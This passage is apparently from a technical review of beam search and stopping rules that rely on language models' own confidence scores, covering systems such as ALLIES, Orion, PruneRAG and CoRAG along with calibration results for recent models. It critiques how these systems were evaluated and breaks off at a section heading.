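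Majority voting often does better than more complex methods when both use the same amount of compute. With a limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote over independent answers matched or beat both Reflexion and multi-agent debate on all five of their datasets. ALLIES with generated documents uses 5,510 tokens per question, enough for 16 GENREAD answers at 342 tokens each, but Sun and colleagues compared it with a single GENREAD answer.

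Majority voting becomes less accurate with more samples on questions the model usually gets wrong. Wang and colleagues model each question as having a fixed probability p that a sampled answer is correct. With two possible answers, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. A good scorer could still give the correct minority answer the highest score when p is below 0.5, so a comparison with voting should report results on those questions separately.

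These controls concern the choice of the final answer. Evaluating the pruning also requires counting how often it removes the most promising branch, and no such count exists for ALLIES. *PAC-CF* (2026) counted this in searches over an AI agent's possible actions. Keeping the four highest-scoring candidates removed the best continuation in 64.4% of the cases examined, and keeping six removed it in 39.1%.

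### The human check of 100 scores

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues checked the scores of 100 randomly chosen samples by hand and found that 93% "align with the requirements for score calculation". They conclude that this confirms the rationale for using a language model as the scorer. They don't say who checked the scores or whether the checkers knew the benchmark's answers.

The requirements are presumably the prompt's score bands, which describe how strong the evidence is. A wrong answer's score can therefore meet them. In the driver's-licence search, for example, a checker who compared the 0.8 score for "1903" with the extracted evidence would have approved the score.

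Scores can all pass the check and still have poor calibration and AUROC, as an extreme invented case shows. Suppose all 100 answers have some supporting passage and the model scores each one 0.8. All the scores fit the top band, so all 100 pass. If 38 of the answers are correct, in line with ALLIES's accuracy on Natural Questions, the expected calibration error is 0.42. The AUROC is 0.5, because every correct answer ties with every incorrect one.

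The check does support the narrower claim that GPT-3.5-Turbo usually followed the scoring instructions. With 100 samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. A one-round search on Natural Questions chooses among four scored answers, so even at a rate of 93%, about a quarter of such searches would contain at least one misapplied score if errors were independent.

A proper measurement would have taken little extra work. At six scores per question, the Natural Questions run produced over 21,000 scored answers to questions whose correct answers were known, enough to calculate both calibration and within-question AUROC.

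Wang and colleagues measured this with GPT-4 on 100 questions per dataset. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 accepted 99.4% of its correct answers but also 97.1% of its wrong ones. Its judgements were right 67.5% of the time, almost exactly what it would have achieved by accepting everything. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 rejected 46.1% of its wrong answers when asked a yes-or-no question, but only 11.5% when asked for a probability between 0 and 1, the format ALLIES uses. The MATH problems involve no retrieved evidence, so these rates may not carry over to ALLIES, but they show that a model can produce plausible-looking scores while rarely identifying its own errors.

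### Ties and the proposal to rank answers together

The human check also showed that the model sometimes gave the same score to two answers that both addressed the question, even though one was more accurate. The program might then return the worse answer. Sun and colleagues call these cases rare and blame the scoring prompt, which they describe as too coarse to assess more than general relevance.

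Ties may be more common than "rare" suggests. If the model always scores in multiples of 0.1, as in the paper's examples, an answer that reaches the threshold can score only 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. If all four answers in a round reach it, at least two must tie. A random sample of scores would also be a poor way to find ties, because few of the sampled scores would belong to the same question.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose having the model rank all the candidate answers together several times and combining the rankings by vote. They left this for future work, and later studies have tested related methods. A joint ranking would suit pruning and the final choice, which depend only on order, and would let the model compare rival answers, and possibly their evidence, directly. Deciding when to stop the search would still need a separate score, because a ranking always puts some answer first,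 even when all the answers are wrong.

The proposed voting would help only with inconsistent judgements. *PAC-CF* found that repeated evaluation can reduce random variation in a model's scores and still leave persistent ranking errors. If GPT-3.5-Turbo reliably scores the wrong answer "1903" highest because a passage mentions the 1903 Act, voting ten times will give the same wrong answer.

### The effect of beam width and depth

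Sun and colleagues varied both the beam width and the maximum number of rounds, or depth, from 1 to 4 on Natural Questions. Accuracy peaked at a width of 2. They say that a wider beam gives the model more chances to make mistakes, and that the model struggles to rank many candidates and pick the best. If they are right, the lower accuracy at widths above 2 is indirect evidence that the scores are weak.

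With at most two rounds, however, width matters only on questions where no first-round answer reaches the threshold. When the search continues, widths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce 2, 4, 6 and 8 answers in the second round. A width of 4 prunes nothing in the first round, because there are only four answers to keep.

Several explanations for the peak remain. One, close to Sun and colleagues' own, is that the more answers the model scores, the more likely it is to give the highest score to a wrong answer it has overrated. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) calls this effect overestimation bias. It can occur even if the model scores each answer as accurately as before.

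The peak could also be partly random variation. Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, and one of four noisy results would be the highest even if beam width had no effect. They used only the test set of Natural Questions, so they probably chose the width on the same questions they used for the main result, which would bias that result slightly upwards. Random variation is an even more likely explanation if the reported 19 calls per question are a measured average, because width could then have affected fewer than 4% of the answers.

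A larger beam doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), beam search guided by a language-model judge improved with larger budgets in every setting, although it didn't always beat generating a response directly. The judge rated each partial response on its potential to become a good complete response, whereas ALLIES rates the current answer.

Depth had a smaller effect, but accuracy declined at a depth of 4. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to distracting text added by later rounds, since two rounds usually provide enough background. Deleting earlier answers could also be the cause, because it does more damage in a longer search. If returning the highest-scoring answer from any round eliminated the decline, deletion would be the likely cause.

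The nearly flat depth curve also suggests that pruning contributed little to the 38.0 on Natural Questions, since one round, in which pruning can't change the result, did almost as well as two. The scores' main effect was to pick one answer out of four.

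## Other search systems that rank branches by the model's own score

ALLIES scores a branch by its current answer. Four other systems instead score the steps of a solution, the retrieved documents, the answer to a sub-question, or a whole chain of retrievals. All four calculate the score from token probabilities rather than prompting the model to write a number, so ties are rare.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that search over a language model's partial solutions. It concludes that search works best when the result can be checked reliably, as it often can in mathematics and programming, for example with a numerical checker or unit tests. It describes the scoring for retrieval tasks as "fragile if noisy". The survey gives no measurements to support this judgement, but the results of the four systems are broadly consistent with it.

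### Scoring each reasoning step

*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applies beam search to the steps of a solution, without retrieval. For mathematical word problems, the model writes a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. Each line of the program is a step, and a branch is an unfinished program.

The score of a branch with steps s¹ to sᵀ is a product over the steps:

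E = ∏ₜ P(sᵗ)^λ · C(sᵗ)^(1−λ).

P is the likelihood of the step, meaning the probability the model assigned to it when generating it. C is the model's confidence that the step is correct. To obtain C, the software prompts the model with the question, the steps so far, and a choice between "(A) Correct" and "(B) Incorrect" for the latest step, then reads the probability of the token "A". C is almost the same as P(True), except that the probability of "A" is not divided by the combined probability of the two options. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5, which counts P and C equally.

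Because the score is a product, one bad step lowers a branch's score for the rest of the search. Suppose two branches have equal values of P, and their C values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 in the first and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 in the second. The products of the C values are 0.16 and 0.34, so the second branch ranks higher even though two of its three steps have lower C values.

The score needs to include the earlier steps because a later step can be correct in itself and still pass on a mistake, which a score for the last step alone would miss. One worked example in the evaluation prompt is a program that stores the wrong area as its result. The prompt labels that line incorrect but labels the next line, which returns the result, correct, with a note that the value is wrong.

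The product also penalizes long solutions and wordy steps, and the published formula doesn't correct for length.

#### Pruning by sampling

With a beam width of k, the model writes n continuations of each branch, and the program keeps k of the nk candidates. It can simply keep the highest-scoring ones, as ALLIES does, or it can draw the survivors at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

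exp(E / τ).

The *temperature* τ controls how much the scores matter. If two candidates score 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring one a 60% chance of being drawn first, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 88%. As τ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary beam search.

Sampling lets some branches survive that the model has underrated. It also makes the final beam more varied, which helps if the program takes a majority vote over its answers. The randomness accumulates over many steps, so Xie and colleagues halved the temperature after each one. For a single solution instead of a vote, randomness generally reduced accuracy, so they set τ to 0. Their best-known result, 80.2% on the GSM8K benchmark of school mathematics problems, therefore used no sampling to prune branches.

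#### Accuracy and cost

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with a beam width of 5 and 16 continuations per branch, so each step had up to 80 candidates.

| Method on GSM8K, with Codex | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 72.0 | 300 |
| Majority vote over independent programs | 80.4 | 7,400 |
| Beam search, one final program | 80.2 | 27,700 |
| Beam search with sampling, majority vote | 85.5 | 550,000 |

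Beam search was 8.2 points more accurate than writing a single program, but it used about 90 times as many tokens. A majority vote was just as accurate as beam search and used about a quarter as many tokens. The version that combined sampling with a vote was the most accurate, but it used 74 times as many tokens as the plain vote. Xie and colleagues don't report a plain vote with Codex that used that many tokens.

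A second experiment, with Meta's Llama-2 13B, is a fairer test because both methods used roughly the same amount of computation. Xie and colleagues cut the number of continuations per branch to 2, and both methods chose their final answer by majority vote.

| Benchmark | Majority vote (%) | Tokens | Beam search and vote (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 13,900 | 46.1 | 12,600 |
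| AQuA (algebra) | 30.7 | 6,600 | 31.5 | 6,000 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.2 | 5,900 | 74.6 | 5,000 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 66.2 | 2,700 | 67.7 | 2,500 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7 | 1,900 | 49.6 | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 71.0 | 2,700 | 70.6 | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 1,200 | 74.0 | 1,200 |

This is better evidence for self-scored search than anything in the ALLIES experiments. Both methods end in a vote, so the gains on the five mathematics benchmarks must come from how the search produced its candidates, a process guided by its scores. The search also used slightly fewer tokens.

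On the two commonsense benchmarks, the model reasons in ordinary sentences, known as a *chain of thought*. The search scored 0.4 points lower there than a majority vote over independent chains. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the gain seen in mathematics.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shorter reasoning, which has fewer steps over which errors can accumulate. Their breakdown by length supports this explanation. On GSM8K, the improvement rose from 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps to 9.8 on those with at least nine. On StrategyQA, it rose from 0.3 points on the shortest chains to 3.4 on the longest.

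The scores were also less informative on commonsense questions. Correct solutions scored clearly higher than incorrect ones on GSM8K, but the two distributions barely differed on StrategyQA, where most low-scoring predictions were still correct. Pruning with scores like those on StrategyQA is close to pruning at random, whatever the length of the reasoning.

A wrong chain can score well, as in one StrategyQA question about whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The benchmark's answer is yes, because Freya is a goddess of both war and love. The model generated one chain in which Freya is Norse, the other two are Greek, and the answer is therefore no. The first two statements are true and the conclusion seems to follow, so the chain received high confidence scores.

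In another case, the model gave low scores to a program that correctly calculated how much yarn two people had used. Xie and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor variable names. The program had stored the fraction 1/4 under the name "yarn_mariah", which sounds like an amount of yarn.

#### Testing the two parts of the score

Xie and colleagues also ran the search with each part of the score alone. On GSM8K, accuracy was 77.1% with only the likelihood P, 74.5% with only the confidence C, and 80.2% with both. Asking the model to judge its steps therefore added 3.1 points over likelihood alone. In discussing this test, they define λ the opposite way from their main formula, but they state which score each run used.

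C was the worse guide even though Xie and colleagues found that it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than P did. This may be because they measured the separation on predictions pooled over many problems, so C may mainly identify easy problems, like scorer A in the invented example. They don't report how well either score separates correct from incorrect predictions for the same problem, so this explanation is untested.

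The search ends when the solutions are complete or after 16 steps, and it has no score threshold. An inflated score can therefore remove a good branch but can't end the search too early.

### Scoring the retrieved documents

*Think Before You Retrieve* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2025) presents Orion, a beam search over reformulated queries. Orion returns a ranked list of documents, so it has no answer to score. Its models are small, with 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Vijay and colleagues first trained them to imitate example searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward queries that retrieved well.

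In each round, the model writes several new queries for every branch, with a short passage of reasoning before each query. The program retrieves documents for each query, scores the resulting branches and keeps the best. A search lasts at most five rounds.

#### Ranking by perplexity

To score a branch, the software adds a fixed sentence after the retrieved documents. The sentence gives the round and the latest search query, and then states that "the retrieved documents are relevant to the user query". The score depends on how predictable the model finds this sentence. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*,

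PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. At 0.1 per token it is 10.

Orion ranks branches by how predictable the model finds a sentence saying that the documents it has just read are relevant. The score is 1/PPL, the inverse of the sentence's perplexity, so a more predictable sentence scores higher. This is the same calculation as the length-corrected likelihood of an answer, but applied to text that the software supplies. The idea is that the model should find the sentence more plausible after reading useful documents.

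The score could be a weak signal, because only a few of the tokens concern relevance. If the sentence has 30 tokens and the probability of "relevant" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the score falls by less than 5%.

The length of the query could have a larger effect. The sentence repeats the search query, which the model has just written and can easily predict. In an invented example where the other 30 tokens have an average probability of 0.5, five more query tokens with a probability of 0.95 would raise the score by almost 10%, so a longer query could outrank a better one.

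It is also unclear which tokens count towards the perplexity. In the pseudocode, the sentence is a prompt, and the perplexity appears to be that of the text after it. The prose describes it as the perplexity of the model's relevance judgement. If the model writes its own judgement after the sentence, a confident verdict that the documents are useless could score as well as one that they are relevant.

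#### Retrieval results

Vijay and colleagues compared Orion with much larger models that wrote queries for the same small retriever. They used nDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten documents are ranked, on a 100-point scale. On BRIGHT, a set of retrieval tasks that require reasoning, the 1.2-billion-parameter Orion scored 25.2 and the best larger model, GPT-4.1, scored 22.1. On SciFact, which tests finding evidence about scientific claims, Orion scored 77.6 and the best larger model scored 72.6.

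Orion's training data included searches based on SciFact, which may explain part of its lead there. BRIGHT wasn't in the training data, so Orion's result on it is better evidence of general search skill. Orion scored 65.3 on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that was in the training data, compared with 84.1 for DeepRetrieval, an earlier model trained to write queries.

None of the appendix experiments isolates the ranking by perplexity. The closest available comparison is between results in different tables, for the same trained 1.2-billion-parameter model with and without beam search:

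| Benchmark | Without beam search | With beam search |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| SciFact | 73.2 | 77.6 |
| NFCorpus (biomedical retrieval) | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| HotpotQA | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| FEVER | 64.3 | 65.3 |

Beam search helped on all five, but it also tries several queries where the other version tries one, so choosing the surviving branches at random might have produced part of the gain. The size of the gain on BRIGHT is also uncertain, because the appendix lists 24.9 instead of 25.2 for this model and 24.1 instead of 21.2 for the smallest.

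#### A stopping rule that appears to use the labels

The search ends early if any surviving branch "achieves retrieval success". Vijay and colleagues don't define success separately for test time, but every related definition in their work depends on the benchmark's labels. During training, a search ends when the target document appears among the top results. They also measure success by whether target documents appear there, and in a worked example from HotpotQA, a search succeeds when the target is in the top five.

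The published test-time search therefore appears to check the labels after each round and stop once it has found the target. If so, it uses an oracle stopping rule. A user searching for an unknown document has no such label, and would have to run all five rounds or rely on a self-score that can cause false stops.

An oracle stopping rule inflates the results because it ends the search while the target ranks high, before another query can push it back down the list. The rule probably favours beam search in particular, since each surviving branch is another chance to trigger the stop. Vijay and colleagues also chart the round in which the larger models succeeded, so those models may have had the same advantage. In that case, the comparison between models could still be fair, but the absolute scores would overstate performance in real use.

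### Scoring answers to sub-questions

Jiao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PruneRAG*, score the answers to sub-questions instead of provisional answers to the original question. Their system splits a question into a tree. At each node, the program retrieves five documents, and the model decides whether they are enough to answer that node's question. If so, it writes an answer, and the program calculates

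Confidence(A) = exp((1/|A|) Σ log P(aᵢ)),

where |A| is the number of tokens in the answer and P(aᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i as it wrote it. This is again the length-corrected likelihood.

If the confidence is above 0.95, the program accepts the answer and stops work on that node. Otherwise it rejects the answer, and the model either splits the question in two or, if the question can't be split, picks out key names and terms for one more retrieval. When no open nodes remain, the model combines the results from the bottom of the tree up.

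A threshold of 0.95 is very strict for short answers. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 just passes, with a confidence of 0.953, but it would fail if the last probability were 0.85. A longer answer can pass more easily with one doubtful token. If ten tokens in an 11-token answer each have a probability of 0.99, the other can be as low as 0.65 and the answer will still pass, even if that token is the crucial part of a name or date.

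The program compares each answer's score with a fixed threshold to decide whether to stop working on that part of the question. It never ranks nodes against each other or deletes the weaker ones, so despite the system's name, it doesn't prune in the sense of beam search.

A wrong answer that passes is a false stop for that node, and the mistake can carry into the answers above it in the tree. Jiao and colleagues give an example in which ProbTree, an earlier tree-based system, had to compare the directors of two films. ProbTree retrieved evidence that Norman Walker directed *The Fortunate Fool* but accepted "Terry Jones" as the director, which led to a wrong final answer. On the same question, PruneRAG rejected a low-confidence answer, searched again and found Walker.

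#### What the confidence check adds

Jiao and colleagues tested the system with particular parts removed, using Qwen3-8B and 500 questions from each of three multi-step benchmarks. The first three columns of figures are exact-match percentages.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Retrievals per HotpotQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.6 | 41.2 | 17.6 | 2.0 |
| No confidence check | 53.4 | 39.6 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
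| Splits every question | 42.0 | 32.0 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Never accepts an early answer | 37.8 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 3.3 |

The confidence check improved accuracy by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.4 points, or 16, 8 and 7 questions. Each difference could be partly chance, but all three are in the same direction. The check added only about 0.1 retrievals per question. Since every rejected answer leads to at least one more retrieval unless the tree has reached its limit, the check probably overruled the model on a small minority of questions.

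The model's yes-or-no assessment of whether it can answer matters much more than its confidence score. When the system ignored this assessment and split every question, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 14.6 points and the number of retrievals more than doubled. The confidence score is a second check on answers the model has already decided to give.

Jiao and colleagues also varied the threshold. Accuracy was highest at 0.95 and unstable below 0.5, where the system accepted answers too early. The peak accuracies on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA are identical to the main results, so Jiao and colleagues probably chose the threshold using the test questions, which would make those results slightly too favourable.

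These tests show that using the score is better than accepting every answer, but they don't show how well the score identifies wrong answers. A useful control would be to reject the same number of answers at random. Some of the improvement may come from searching longer, as in Roh and Han's experiment.

### Scoring a whole chain of retrievals

*Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRAG, which builds chains of sub-queries and gives a short answer to each from the retrieved documents. After up to ten such steps, the model answers the original question. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to do this. For training data, they sampled several chains for each question and kept the one that made the known correct answer most likely.

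At test time the correct answer is unknown, so CoRAG scores each chain by how likely the model is to report failure after it. The prompt for sub-answers tells the model to reply "No relevant information found" when the documents don't help. CoRAG calculates the log-likelihood of this reply given the chain and chooses the chain with the lowest value.

The penalty measures whether the chain seems to have found something, not whether its answer is right. One of CoRAG's chains concerns a poet whose only novel used Thomas Parker Sanborn as a model. Early in the chain, the language model named Emily Brontë as the poet. Nothing in that sub-answer indicated a failed search, so a chain that stopped there could have had a low penalty. The language model later found the right poet, George Santayana, and correctly answered "Spain".

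The penalty might also be too large for chains that recover from a failed search. In another example, the first sub-query, about a wrestler's profession, returned "No relevant information found", but the next ones returned his ring name and then his team. The failure message stays in the chain, which could make the model more likely to produce it again and so raise the penalty. Wang and colleagues don't examine this.

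#### Looking ahead before choosing

CoRAG has three ways to search. *Greedy decoding* builds one chain by always choosing the most likely next token. *Best-of-N* samples N complete chains and keeps the one with the lowest penalty. *Tree search* uses the penalty to choose between sub-queries while the chain is still growing.

At each step of the tree search, the model proposes four sub-queries. For each one, it continues the chain twice, by up to two further steps, and the program averages the penalties of these trial continuations, called *rollouts*:

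penalty(state) = (1/R) Σᵣ log P("No relevant information found" | rollout r), with R = 2.

The program keeps the state with the lowest average and repeats the process from there. This is a beam search of width 1 that scores each state by looking ahead.

Unlike ALLIES's scores, rollouts can give credit to a branch that doesn't yet contain enough information to answer the question. In the earlier example about the album *III*, a rollout from a branch that has only reached Stanton Moore's name could go on to reach his birthplace. Rollouts take considerable extra computation, with up to 16 rollout steps for every step that the search keeps.

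#### Small gains from selection

The table gives exact-match percentages on four multi-step benchmarks. In all but the first row, chains can have up to six steps.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step | 56.5 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Greedy | 70.6 | 54.4 | 48.0 | 27.7 |
| Best of 4 | 71.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 28.1 |
| Tree search | 71.7 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 29.0 |

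Most of the improvement came from longer chains. Going from one step to six with greedy decoding added between 4.3 and 14.1 points. Tree search then added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and best-of-4 added 0.4 to 3.2. The 3.2-point gain was on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, so it amounts to four questions.

On KILT, a collection of knowledge tasks that often need only one retrieval, selection did not help overall. Tree search did slightly worse than greedy decoding on six of the nine validation sets and slightly better on three. Wei and colleagues report that a common form of tree search typically gains 10–40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks are available. The tasks and models differ, but Wei and colleagues would expect a difference in this direction.

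The penalty may be a better score than the small gains in the table suggest. Best-of-N samples its sub-queries with some randomness, so a typical sampled chain may be worse than the greedy one, and selecting by the penalty would have to make up that loss before any gain appeared. Results for random and oracle choices among the same four chains would settle this, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

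CoRAG normally runs for a fixed number of steps, so the penalty can't stop a search. Wang and colleagues also trained a version to decide after each retrieval whether it had enough information. On MuSiQue, stopping early saved tokens but reduced accuracy.

### What the systems score and how their developers tested it

None of the five systems' developers compared the model's scores with random scores for the same candidates, so the tests in the table's last column are all indirect.

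| System | What is scored | How | What the score decides | Separate test of the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIES | Current answer to the original question | The model writes a number from 0 to 1 | Pruning, stopping and the final answer | Only a human check of whether 100 scores followed the instructions |
| Xie and colleagues | Every reasoning step so far | Probability of the step, combined with the probability of "Correct" | Pruning, and the final solution when there is no vote | Partial: each half of the score alone, and scores of correct and incorrect predictions |
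| Orion | Retrieved documents | Inverse perplexity of a sentence stating that they are relevant | Pruning and the final branch | None |
| PruneRAG | Answer to a sub-question | Average token probability (geometric mean) | Whether to accept the answer or search further | Partial: the system with and without the check, and at several thresholds |
| CoRAG | Chain of sub-queries and sub-answers | Likelihood of "No relevant information found", as a penalty | Which chain or next step to keep | None |

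## Measured agreement between self-scores and correct answers

Researchers can test self-scores without running a search. They have a model answer questions with known answers and score each of its responses, then compare the scores with whether the responses were correct. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this for P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that large models were reasonably well calibrated overall. Xiong and colleagues tested verbalized scores in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) and found systematic overconfidence, with most scores being multiples of 5 between 80 and 100.

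### Results for recent models

Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models name the author of a text and state their confidence. The texts included stories, papers, Reddit comments and peer reviews. The task is open-ended, but it depends partly on recognizing writing style, so the results may not carry over to ordinary factual questions.

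| Model | Mean stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answers stated at 25% or more (%) | Accuracy of those answers (%) | Wrong answers stated at 80% or more (% of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 76.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 52.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0 | 16.7 | 28.7 | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3 | 14.8 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 3.3 |

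These scores separated right answers from wrong ones well. Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time when its score was at least 25%, and the table implies about 4% otherwise. A score that showed only whether an answer reached 25% would have an AUROC of 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.90 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.87 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 0.84 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of this separation may come from pooling texts of very different difficulty.

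The table also puts a lower limit on how often a search would stop on a wrong answer. Suppose a search stopped whenever the stated confidence reached 80%, and every correct answer stated at 25% or more also reached 80%. Even then, about 3% of Opus 5.5's stops would be on wrong answers, as would 13% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% to 19% of the two Gemini models'. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at least about half of the answers stated at 80% or more were wrong. Its stated confidence averaged 43%, but only 5% of its answers were correct.

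A better-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. About three-quarters require a written answer instead of multiple choice, and many are mathematics problems, so the test doesn't measure only factual knowledge. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes its measure of calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly, with an error of 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro answered 32% correctly, with an error of 49 points.

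These errors are very large. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had the same error if it had stated 96% confidence in every answer, as would the other two if they had always stated about 80%. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, though. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models answered it incorrectly, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions have wrong answers in the key. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

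A small calibration error can be uninformative when few answers are correct. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in computer science, an external verifier accepted 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs at one setting, and the model's calibration error was 2.0 points. Scoring every proof zero would have produced an error of 2.3 points, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 could pick out its few successful proofs.

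*EarthRecord* (2026) measured discrimination directly, in agents that answer questions about changes in land from satellite records:

| Model | AUROC | Mean score when right | Mean score when wrong | Runs scored 0.9 or more (%) | Accuracy of those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 41.3 | 96.4 |
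| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1 | 84.9 |

A threshold of 0.9 would accept almost nothing from Opus 5.5 and almost everything from Gemini 3 Flash. Anyone who replaces the model in a self-scored search therefore has to choose the threshold again, even if the new model is better at ranking answers.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives AUROCs for 33 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On the factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.82, GPT-5.4 0.78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77. GPT-5.4's AUROC fell to 0.65 with all subjects combined, which could happen if its confidence varied between subjects in ways that its accuracy didn't. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score than open ones because the right answer is always among the options.

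Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, to state the confidence they could read from its internal activations. On factual benchmarks that resembled the training questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of its verbalized scores from 0.178 to 0.024. On benchmarks that didn't resemble them, the error fell from 0.542 to 0.113, so some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions.

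### Scores bunched near the top

The clustering that Xiong and colleagues found persists in many models. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), instruction-tuned models answering scientific questions gave only a few distinct scores, most of them high, which did not correlate with accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

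When a model gives nearly all its answers the same score, ranking them by score can be almost impossible. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested models on questions about tables. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 99.5%, but it answered only 76% of questions correctly, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89% and 66% of answers correct, but its scores varied enough to reach an AUROC of 0.81. A model like Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore be much more useful for pruning.

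Models also overrate answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models score all four options of multiple-choice questions separately. Only one option can be right, so the four scores should add up to 100%. Depending on the scoring method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and from 135% to 243% when it was presented as a user's.

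When the scores total 315%, the average option scores 79%, just below the stopping threshold in ALLIES. Several contradictory answers could then pass the threshold in the same round. ALLIES scores each answer in a separate call, so the procedure would not detect the contradiction.

### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that verbalized scores mainly reflect how ready the model is to stand by an answer. This could explain why the scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well.

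In the experiment, the model answered a question, then scored its answer in a separate call. In a third call, it received the answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know." Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for the same scores, one for predicting whether the answer was correct and one for predicting whether the model would give it to a user. Across eight models and several benchmarks and prompts, the AUROC for giving the answer was higher by 0.16 on average.

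This gap alone doesn't prove much, because it could appear even if the score contained only evidence about correctness. If the model abstained whenever the score was low, the score would predict abstention very well, but it would predict correctness less well because the evidence is imperfect. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbalized score that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. This supports Kumaran's interpretation if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness.

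That condition plausibly holds for the four models that answered without reasoning first. Their token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for their numeric verbalized scores. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave more than 98% of its answers a score of 100.

The condition is doubtful for reasoning models. Such a model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final response, so the answer's token probabilities are close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In four of the seven comparisons available for these models, verbalized scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. Most of the questions were multiple choice, including a converted version of SimpleQA, a factual benchmark that normally requires written answers.

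Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered and before it saw the question about abstaining. A simple classifier using these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) better than whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.66).

If this account is right, a threshold on a verbalized score is not fully independent of the model. The software enforces the threshold, but the search stops at roughly the point where the model would settle on an answer. Evidence that makes a wrong answer easy to defend could therefore stop the search just as evidence for a correct answer would.

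### P(True) compared with likelihood

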